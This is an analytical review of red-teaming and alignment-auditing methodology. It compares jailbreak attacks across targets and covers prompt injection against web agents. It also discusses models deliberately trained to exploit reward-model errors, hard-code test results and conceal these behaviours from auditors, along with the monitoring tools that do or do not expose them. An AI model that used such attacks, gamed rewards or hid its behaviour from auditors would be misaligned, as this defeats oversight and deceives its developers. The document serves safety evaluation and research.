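The other results were less alarming. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert median of 42% at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the four internal biology tests, by one point, and o3 was itself below the capability level that OpenAI classed as "High".

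Removing refusals revealed no additional cybersecurity capability, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Even after special training, the model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI decided to release the model partly because it concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area.

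The study was a serious attempt to find the worst case but may have fallen short. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that better tools might have improved the results. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

A weak test can give inconclusive results even when the target cooperates. In September 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had probably become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

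### Ability and robustness

Testing a willing target shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how hard those safeguards are to defeat. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* similarly describes capability as the upper limit of the threat and the model's willingness to cooperate as the critical variable within that limit.

The quantities in Nikolić and colleagues' study make the difference explicit:

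share of requests usefully answered = share answered at all × share of those answers that are useful

Testing on a willing target measures only the last term. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved most of the model's accuracy, so it would look excellent to a tester using a willing target. Yet it got the 70-billion-parameter Llama to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions it had been told to refuse. The model's original accuracy on those questions was 79.2%, so the attack could have produced correct answers to at most about 16% of them. With PAIR on school maths, the main limit was instead the share of answers that were useful.

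How much this matters depends on who can obtain a version that does not refuse. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model, so an estimate of its ability is close to an estimate of what attackers will have. If the developer keeps the weights private, attackers have to get past the model's refusals and any filters around it. Two such models could have identical scores in their helpful-only versions even if one gave in to a simple role-play and the other withstood months of expert attacks. Testers who can change a model's weights can also use such changes to bound its robustness, but that requires a different experiment from scoring a helpful-only version.

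### Does removing refusals change what a model can do?

A willing target gives a true upper limit only if making it willing didn't also make it less capable. Much of the evidence that capability can suffer comes from abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that this typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original value. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), a general-purpose model lost an average of 12.3% on ordinary tasks and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, while a military model that was edited more mildly lost only 1–4%. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports little damage to Llama-based models but a significant drop for Qwen 2.5.

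Testers also can't rely on the usual measure of how much an edit has disturbed a model, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to its next words before and after the edit. The model that lost 12.3% had barely changed by that measure. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, likewise found that keeping the measured change small did not limit how much ability a model lost.

Removing refusals doesn't always make a model less capable. Wallace and colleagues removed almost all of a model's refusals through further training and preserved its benchmark scores. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared recent DeepSeek and GLM models with abliterated versions published by other people, using two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Three of the four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the abliterated GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original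 solved 22. This does not establish that refusals had hidden some of the original's ability, because a partial search of the transcripts didn't link the extra successes to refusals. The published versions may also have differed from the originals in other ways, and versions of GLM hosted by outside companies ranked in the opposite order on the same 120 tasks.

The method used to remove refusals seems to matter more than their absence. Crude editing often harms reasoning, but careful retraining can avoid most of the harm. A developer who tests a damaged helpful-only model is likely to underestimate the original model's capabilities, which is a dangerous error.

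Developers can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks that neither refuses. If the willing version does worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low as well. The same check works for testers who have no helpful-only version and have to use a jailbreak. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, both with its jailbreak and with a nearly identical prompt that left out the jailbreak's key element. The model did slightly better with the jailbreak, so the jailbreak probably didn't lower its scores much on the harmful tasks. This inference assumes that what held for harmless chemistry also holds for chemical weapons.

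## Experiments that hold the attack fixed and change the target

Testers often run the same attacks on several models and compare the results. If the best attack on a willing model is also the best on a resisting one, they can develop attacks on whichever model is convenient. If not, results from a willing model could lead them to choose the wrong attacks for a resisting one.

Holding an attack fixed can mean sending every target the same words, such as a jailbreak copied from an internet forum. More often it means running the same procedure, which may produce different inputs for each target. GCG, for example, searches for a new string of characters for each model.

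### HarmBench and the ranking of attacks

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. One target was R2D2, which they made by adversarially training the open model Mistral 7B against GCG. They compared it with Zephyr 7B, another version of Mistral that its developers tuned to be helpful but did not train to avoid harmful output. Llama 2's developers had trained it against several rounds of attacks written by people.

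| Success rate (%) | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | about 66 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN (evolves variations of handwritten jailbreaks) | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks, unchanged | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| Persuasion (rewrites the request to sound more convincing) | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |

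A different attack worked best on each of these targets. AutoDAN was the most effective attack on Zephyr and the least effective on Llama 2, where it did slightly worse than asking directly.

Zephyr also complied with too many plain requests to be much use for comparing attacks. The best attack's success rate was only nine points higher than that of plain requests, and the rates for GCG, TAP and the handwritten jailbreaks were within four points of one another. On R2D2, the rates for the same three ranged from 5.5% to 60.8%.

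Adversarial training was very effective against GCG but barely effective against TAP. On the 200 requests that needed no accompanying text, GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time on Zephyr and never on the adversarially trained R2D2, while TAP's rate fell only from 83.0% to 76.5%. Persuasion did half as well as plain requests on Zephyr but beat them by ten percentage points on R2D2, so a tester who used only Zephyr would have thought persuasion worthless.

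Nguyen and colleagues found similar changes in ranking when they ran eight attacks on three models. When a judge model scored the responses against written criteria, persuasion was the most successful attack on Vicuna, where it worked on all 50 requests. DeepInception, which puts the request inside a layered science-fiction story, was the most successful on Llama 2 and Qwen3, with success rates of 30% and 50% respectively. The leading attack also changed with the judge, and some attacks got more tries than others, so these results don't establish which attack is most efficient.

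Persuasion had scored only 18.9% on Vicuna in *HarmBench*. The two studies used different requests and judges, and they also counted successes differently. Mazeika and colleagues reported the share of persuasive rewrites that worked, while Nguyen and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of five rewrites worked.

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) describes *HarmBench* as a widely adopted standard, but some parts of it have become too easy for current attacks. The attack in *ECHO* (2026) succeeds on all or nearly all cybercrime, chemical and biological requests when the target is Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. A newer attack could hardly improve on that, so those targets are now about as uninformative as Zephyr was in 2024.

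### When the target does the defence's work

Many AI products put a filter in front of the model, and a model that resists attacks can make a bad filter look good. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform for testing different combinations of attackers, defences and targets. They gave chatbots fake secrets, such as account numbers, and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker combined a technique (such as role-play), an invented situation and some form of pressure, and received hints based on earlier rounds.

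They tested two kinds of defence. One had several stages and checked both the incoming message and the reply. The other was deliberately minimal and asked a language model a single yes-or-no question about each message. Each defence ran once on a large model and once on a model about forty times smaller. Most of the attack success rates below come from single runs of 30 rounds:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
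|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several stages, large model | 0.000 | 0.033 | not run | 0.000 |
| Several stages, small model | 0.000 | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 |
| One question, large model | 0.044 | 0.000 | not run | 0.633 |
| One question, small model | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

With the weakest defence in place, the same attacker never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against Ministral 3B. A tester who used only Gemini would have learned almost nothing about the defences. The most elaborate defence scored worst on Gemini because of a single successful attack. Testing only with the stronger defence would have hidden the difference between the targets, since Ministral then looked as safe as GPT-4o.

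Shen and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's instructions to make it share too much under pressure. With the weakest defence, the success rate was 0.100, compared to an average of 0.133 under the ordinary instructions. They conclude that no such change to the instructions can substitute for a different target. The evidence is weak because they tried only one alternative on one model, and three runs with the ordinary instructions gave 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. With so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

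The attacker was in a different state when it faced GPT-4o, so those results aren't strictly comparable to the others. The platform also didn't record which model served as each target. Shen and colleagues inferred this later from request logs, and they are less sure about Gemini and Gemma than about the other two.

Their most useful idea is to separate the defence's contribution from the target's. The ordinary defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker got nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only rounds in which the defence itself blocked the attack or filtered the reply. In one 30-round run, a minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 but an attributed rate of 0.000, because the target refused all 30 attacks unaided. A second run with a different target model gave the same result.

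Someone who saw only the perfect score might use that defence with a model like Ministral 3B, where the attacker beat the two one-question defences in 19 and 21 of 30 rounds.

The attributed rate can also mislead, because a filter that blocks every message would score 1.000 even if the target would have refused all the attacks. The platform therefore also sends blocked attacks to the target and scores the replies without delivering them, so a tester can see how many of the blocked attacks would have worked.

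### What zero successes in 30 rounds leaves open

An attack that fails 30 times may still work occasionally. As with repeated tries at one request, 30 independent rounds all fail with probability (1 − p)^30, where p is the success rate per round. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the usual upper 95% bound on the true success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A result of zero successes in 30 rounds is compatible with a success rate of up to about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of rounds gives a good approximation of this bound, in this case 10%. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to get the bound below 1%.

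The difference between Gemini and Ministral is much too large to come from chance in the individual rounds. But the bound may be too low, because the attacker carries hints from one round to the next, so the rounds are not independent. The three GPT-4o runs suggest that this matters. If every round had the average success rate of 13.3%, a run of 30 would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time, yet one of the three had none. This could be luck, or it could be that some runs start badly and never recover. A tester would need separate runs to detect that problem, since adding rounds to a single run wouldn't solve it.

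### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. Franco tested all three with a persuasion attack, which rewrites each request once without feedback from the target, and with TAP, which uses the target's replies to guide its search.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
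|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP: success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attempts that got any reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion: success rate among replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| TAP: success rate among replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

How much the models differ in vulnerability depends on the attack. Opus 4.8 was seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5 to persuasion but less than twice as vulnerable to TAP. By the paper's counts, TAP had the most successes against all three models, although on Fable 5.1 its margin over persuasion was only 685 to 597. The paper nonetheless says in places that persuasion was the strongest attack on Fable 5.1.

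A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. This is stricter than using a single judge, but nobody has checked the results by hand on a large scale. One judge confirmed 20% of the responses it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. Fable 5 was the most robust model however many votes were required, but if one or two votes had been enough, the least robust would have been Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1.

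The attack also wasn't entirely fixed, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two targets, with a newer attacker model. Persuasion was 18 times as successful on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while TAP was less than twice as successful. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, so the newer attacker probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

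That assumption is doubtful. Persuasion depends on a single rewrite, while TAP can discard a bad one and try again, so a better writer could help persuasion much more than TAP. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both models faced the same attacker.

Franco also concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes mostly from declining to reply, because the rates among replies are similar. The arithmetic is right, but declining to reply to harmful requests is part of what safety training is for. Each model's rate among replies also covers a different set of requests. Fable 5 may have declined the requests on which it was most likely to fail, which would make its rate hard to interpret, as Claude Opus 4's refusals did for its score on SecureBio's biology test.

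The overall rates also depend on the mix of harms tested, and a different mix could have changed the ranking. The two attacks together succeeded on 26.7% of phishing and ransomware requests to Opus 4.8 but almost never on such requests to either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where the attacks succeeded on 45.6% of requests. Fable 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate but was the worst of the three on misinformation.

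### When inability looks like resistance

It is particularly hard to tell whether an AI agent refused a harmful task or was unable to do it, because the agent may have to complete many steps on a website before it can do any harm.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested agents on a Reddit-like forum and a copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site. The attacker could post ordinary content, such as an issue or a comment, and used it to tell the agent to do something harmful, like deleting the user's project. The researchers recorded separately whether the attack diverted the agent from its task and whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

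Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". A tester who counted only completed attacks would have thought the agents fairly resistant, even though many had started to follow the attacker. A more capable agent that was just as easy to divert would do more damage.

An agent can also avoid an attack by never reading it. One of the user's tasks in *WASP* is to comment on an issue to say that someone is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can do this without reading the issue description, which contains the attack. In the paper's harder version, the right comment depends on the description, so the agent has to read it.

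Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, made the attacker's goal much easier to achieve. An attack succeeds as soon as the agent clicks a planted button or link. They ran 630 tests on each of six models and separately measured how many of 18 ordinary tasks each model could complete when there was no attack. These are the results for three of them:

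| | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate of the six models, at 17%. But it completed only four of the 18 ordinary tasks (22%), so in many tests it may have got lost before it reached the button. Dividing the attack success rate by the completion rate wouldn't correct for this, because an agent can click the button during a task that it never finishes.

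Inability probably doesn't explain all of Maverick's low score. On one calendar task, it never clicked the button when the planted text was generic, but it clicked 23% of the time when the text mentioned the task. The new wording didn't make the button easier to click, so Maverick must have been able to click it in at least some of the tests where it didn't.

*SkillHarm* (2026) separates these possibilities more directly. It places its attacks in "skills", packages of files that an agent loads to help with a particular kind of job. It reports the usual ASR, the ASR among runs in which the agent engaged with the malicious file, and the share of runs in which the agent noticed something suspicious and explicitly refused. A low overall ASR with few refusals suggests that something other than resistance stopped the attacks.

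Similar confusion can arise with ordinary chat models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first asked plainly and then placed inside known jailbreaks. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points among the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

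Those three may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues list other explanations. The models might not have understood the disguised requests, or they might have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. The judge could also have made mistakes. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", Maple and colleagues recommend looking at safety scores alongside ability scores.

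### Separating stance from other differences

Shen and colleagues conclude that the target's alignment determines whether an attack can succeed at all. The large difference in success rates shows that the choice of target matters, but the experiment can't establish that alignment is the reason, because the targets differed in much more than alignment. Ministral 3B was the smallest of the four, and a small model might reveal a secret because it is bad at following instructions, not because it had less safety training.

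*HarmBench* provides some evidence that size isn't usually the main reason some models resist attacks better than others. Across six families of open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. The differences between families were large, which suggests that training matters more, though training includes many things besides teaching a model to refuse. The researchers couldn't switch off the filters on Claude and Gemini, so those scores describe the whole system and not only the model.

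Zephyr and R2D2 are a better test of stance because both started from Mistral 7B and their developers used much of the same training code. The match isn't exact, and R2D2 scored slightly lower than another version of Mistral on a test of conversational ability (6.0 compared to 6.5). But lack of ability can't explain why GCG almost always failed on R2D2, because TAP succeeded on the same model 60.8% of the time.

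This pair also shows the risk of choosing attacks based on a willing target. AutoDAN and GCG were the two most successful attacks on Zephyr. A tester who used only those two on R2D2 would have measured success rates of 17.0% and 5.5% and concluded that the model was fairly robust. TAP, which ranked fourth on Zephyr, was the most successful attack on R2D2.

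## Experiments on models trained to hide a behaviour

Adversarial training taught R2D2 to refuse harmful requests. The target of an alignment audit resists differently, discussing almost anything except its own hidden behaviour. Auditors use investigative tools where other red-teamers use jailbreaks, but they face the same problem in drawing conclusions from their results, because a tool that exposes a talkative target may fail on a secretive one.

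*AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is the most direct controlled test of how a target model's cooperation or resistance affects red-teaming results. It contains four versions of each hidden behaviour, some easier to find than others, and the researchers ran the same tools on all of them.

### The auditing game

The method comes from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organised at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. The team invented 52 errors that these models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit most of them.

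The resulting model readily admitted to seeking high scores, which would have let investigators find the problem quickly, so the researchers also trained it never to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the cause, and the fourth was the only team without access to the training data.

An experiment with one model and four teams is too small to show which tools work, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one.

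### How the 56 targets differ

Each of the main targets is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company, and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a particular trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another inserts messages about AI welfare into its output when its task appears to be generating training data.

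Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that researchers had observed the behaviour in tests of a model called PRISM-4. These documents contain no examples for the model to copy, but after training on them, it behaves as they describe when told that it is PRISM-4.

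Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, the models trained on demonstrations described their behaviour in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so for about 51%. They considered this unrealistic because auditors worry most about future models capable enough to hide their misalignment. A model that discloses its behaviour is also a poor test of auditing tools, since the auditor can find the behaviour just by asking.

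They therefore trained every model against confession, again in two ways. Both methods used the confessions extracted from a model playing PRISM-4 and the rewritten versions of those confessions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target to produce the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO worked better. In the first release of the models, it reduced confessions to about 1% for models trained on demonstrations and 2% for those trained on documents.

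Both methods also include demonstrations of the behaviour, so that the model keeps misbehaving while it learns not to talk about it. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 target models.

In an average of 11% of the training pairs for the first KTO models, the answer to imitate was mistakenly a message from the user, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then generated a user reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found these generated replies in 20% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO models. This could have made those targets easier or harder to audit for reasons unrelated to concealment. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The audit results below come from the corrected version unless stated otherwise.

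### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that its target has a planted behaviour. In each experiment, it can chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it has to settle on its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

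Some tools are "black-box", meaning they use only the target's inputs and outputs. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer, which the target then continues. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion has the target continue raw text outside any conversation. The agent can also read the results of Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested the target in a range of scenarios.

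Three of these tools have "scaffolded" versions, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, runs them all on the target and returns the results.

White-box tools use the model's internal activity. Steering adds a fixed pattern to that activity, for example to push the model towards honesty. Sparse autoencoders break the activity down into recognisable concepts. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words.

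| Tool given to the agent | Success across all 56 targets |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did much better than the unscaffolded ones, although they use the same techniques. Without scaffolding, the agent typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

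### From the easiest group to the hardest

The agent's success rate differed widely between groups of targets, which the overall averages don't show. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

The value of the tools fell even more sharply. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool, 2.1 points is about five extra successes, which could easily be chance. An auditor who chose scaffolded text completion for its 22-point overall advantage would have gained almost nothing on these targets.

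White-box tools followed a similar pattern, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowering it on the KTO-trained targets.

An extra tool could make the auditor worse, even though the agent was free to ignore it, because the agent had a limited budget and tended to follow whatever the tool produced. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. With Petri's results, the agent found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared to 17 with plain chat, but it found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs, compared to 60 with plain chat.

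Even good evidence didn't always help the agent. One model cheats at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Plain chat was harder to defeat because the models were trained not to confess to the behaviour, but they still showed it. A model that flatters every user will also flatter the auditor, even if it never admits to flattery. A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' LessWrong post, who had spoken to the researchers, said plain chat also succeeded because the training against confession works well for many behaviours but not at all for others, and because ten guesses is a generous allowance.

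Another commenter was surprised that the white-box tools became so much less effective, because the training had used only conversations and never targeted tools that read internal activity. One plausible explanation is that the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all examined the target while it processed 50 generic questions about itself. The training had taught it to deflect such questions, so its internal activity may have changed along with its answers.

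### What a failed audit is worth

These success rates measure whether the agent can identify a hidden behaviour when it knows there is one. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is one, and may report problems that a normal model doesn't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no implanted behaviour. It correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 49% of the time under one set of instructions and 53% under another. Its false reports were mostly vague, benign-sounding goals that could apply to almost any model, which *AuditBench*'s judge is supposed to reject.

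Someone who had tested an audit only on the easiest group would give a clean result too much weight. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects a hidden behaviour 51.3% of the time, as in the easiest group, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model has no such behaviour by about 2.1 (1/0.487). At the hardest group's 22.2%, the factor is only about 1.3 (1/0.778). Neither is strong evidence that the behaviour is absent.

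### Two differences at once

The easiest and hardest groups differ both in how the researchers implanted the behaviour and in how they trained the models not to confess to it. Only the second difference is a form of resistance, so the fall from 51.3% to 22.2% doesn't measure the effect of resistance alone.

The results for scaffolded text completion help to separate the two:

| Targets | Success with scaffolded text completion |
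|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations, then SFT or KTO | about 31% |

The last figure follows from the overall rate of 58.0%, because the four groups are the same size. Replacing SFT with KTO lowered the tool's rate by only four points on models trained on documents, while implanting the behaviour through demonstrations instead of documents lowered it by more than 50.

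A fairly simple explanation is that a model trained on documents has learned to predict thousands of written statements about what PRISM-4 does wrong. In text completion, the model continues documents, so it can reproduce those statements without answering as PRISM-4. A model trained on demonstrations has only learned to act in a certain way and hasn't been given a written description to repeat.

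A model's confession rate is a poor guide to how hard the model will be to audit. The document-trained KTO models hardly ever confessed, but text completion exposed most of them.

Other tools show the same divide. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a white-box method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the most prominent direction of change. The method did much better than earlier ones on *AuditBench* models trained on documents, but performed close to the baseline on those trained on demonstrations.

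Training against confession still affects the results. On models trained on demonstrations, the scaffolded tools gave a modest advantage after SFT, but most of it disappeared after KTO. KTO therefore reduced these tools' effectiveness most on the targets that were already difficult.

The clearest evidence of the effect of training against confession comes from testing one model before and after that training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Marks and colleagues' model using Llama 3.3 70B. They tried user sampling and having the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, neither of which the training covered. Both techniques revealed the hidden objective before the training and almost entirely failed after it, so the model had learned to conceal the objective in situations that its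 training didn't include.

Training against confession may not always generalise as well as it did in the replication. On the original model, the same two techniques still revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples after this training. The replication used a different base model and a simpler training method, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

The replication also found a white-box clue that remained after the training. One concept in a sparse autoencoder became active both when the model exploited the invented errors and when it read the documents about them. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they weren't sure the clue would have helped someone who didn't.

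### Targets that are hard to read without hiding anything

A tool can also fail on a target for reasons unrelated to concealment. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to show harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, and didn't train any of them against confessing it. White-box tools still found the habit far more easily in some models than in others.

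An activation oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in new models trained on their outputs. The new models showed the habit about as often as the originals and had not been trained to hide anything.

Szablewski and colleagues point out that *AuditBench* didn't match the strength of the behaviour across its versions. If training with KTO or on demonstrations left a model misbehaving less often, the model would be harder to catch even if it were no better at concealment. All 56 targets showed their behaviour more than the untrained Llama did, but this doesn't establish that the four versions showed it equally.

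Training can also make a model harder to interpret by damaging it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the small models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This is a good reason to check models for damage, although a correlation among 19 models doesn't prove that damage caused the failures.

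After correcting the KTO data, Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the retrained models. These kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests, though they sometimes went off topic or made up facts. All three had learned their behaviour from documents, so the check didn't cover the hardest group.

### Tools tuned on easier targets

Most of the tools have settings to choose, such as how strongly to steer the model or how much of a sparse autoencoder's output to discard as noise. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these using 12 of the 56 targets. The 12 covered six behaviours and both ways of implanting them, but all had been trained with SFT not to confess. Full agent runs were too expensive for this, so the researchers used quicker tests of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence.

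Some of the drop on KTO-trained targets may therefore come from the settings. The best steering strength for an SFT-trained model might be wrong for a KTO-trained one, and a filter tuned on the first could discard useful output from the second. Choosing attacks on Zephyr and then using them on R2D2 carries the same risk. Tuning a second set of tools on KTO-trained models and running both sets on new behaviours would show how much of the drop comes from the settings.

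Tuning is a much less likely explanation for the gap between documents and demonstrations, because the 12 models included some that learned from documents and some that learned from demonstrations. Tuning also didn't prevent scaffolded text completion from working on KTO-trained models that had learned from documents.

The scores on SFT-trained targets may be somewhat too high, since 12 of those 28 targets are the ones used for tuning. One of the 12 is a document-trained model that argues against AI regulation, which Sheshadri and colleagues use as a case study. The agent identified this behaviour in none of 16 runs with plain chat, but in 14 with the activation oracle. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on a model already used for tuning.

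The other case study, a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, is better evidence because its behaviour wasn't among the six. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the agent identified the demonstration-trained SFT version in all 16 runs. The model often wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. None of the white-box tools helped.

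Tools developed separately from *AuditBench* can also test whether the hardest group is hard for every tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained a small add-on that makes a copy describe its own behaviour. They never trained the add-on on *AuditBench* targets, but it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56. The investigator agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues' latest figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%. The two teams probably used different versions of the KTO models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

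*WaXup* (2026) improves on this idea by adding models with averaged weights to the add-on's training. It used the smaller *AuditBench* targets, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from Qwen 3 14B. The rate of correct self-descriptions rose by 7.3 percentage points on the models trained on demonstrations and KTO, and by 3.7 points on those trained on documents and SFT. The relative gains imply a final rate of about 23–24% in both groups.

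With this tool, the groups that were hardest and easiest for the investigator agent were about equally difficult. These figures are rates of correct answers from the target, not successful audits, and they come from a different base model. But they suggest that how hard a target is to audit depends on the tool as well as the target's training.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning added

Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour by briefly training a finished model on one subject. Such narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concentrated trace in the model's internal activity, which may make the behaviour unusually easy to find. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will also help with natural ones.

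Two experiments suggest that natural behaviours could be harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues mixed examples of a habit into the original training data of a small open model instead of adding them afterwards. The habit was generally harder to find with activation oracles and steering in models trained this way than in those trained by the other six methods.

Shenoy and colleagues tested two *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and never revealed it under questioning. With the add-on trained on ordinary Llama, the two models described their behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers. When the researchers trained new add-ons on the *AuditBench* models themselves, which already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An auditor of a newly developed model would similarly have no earlier version known to be free of the behaviour.

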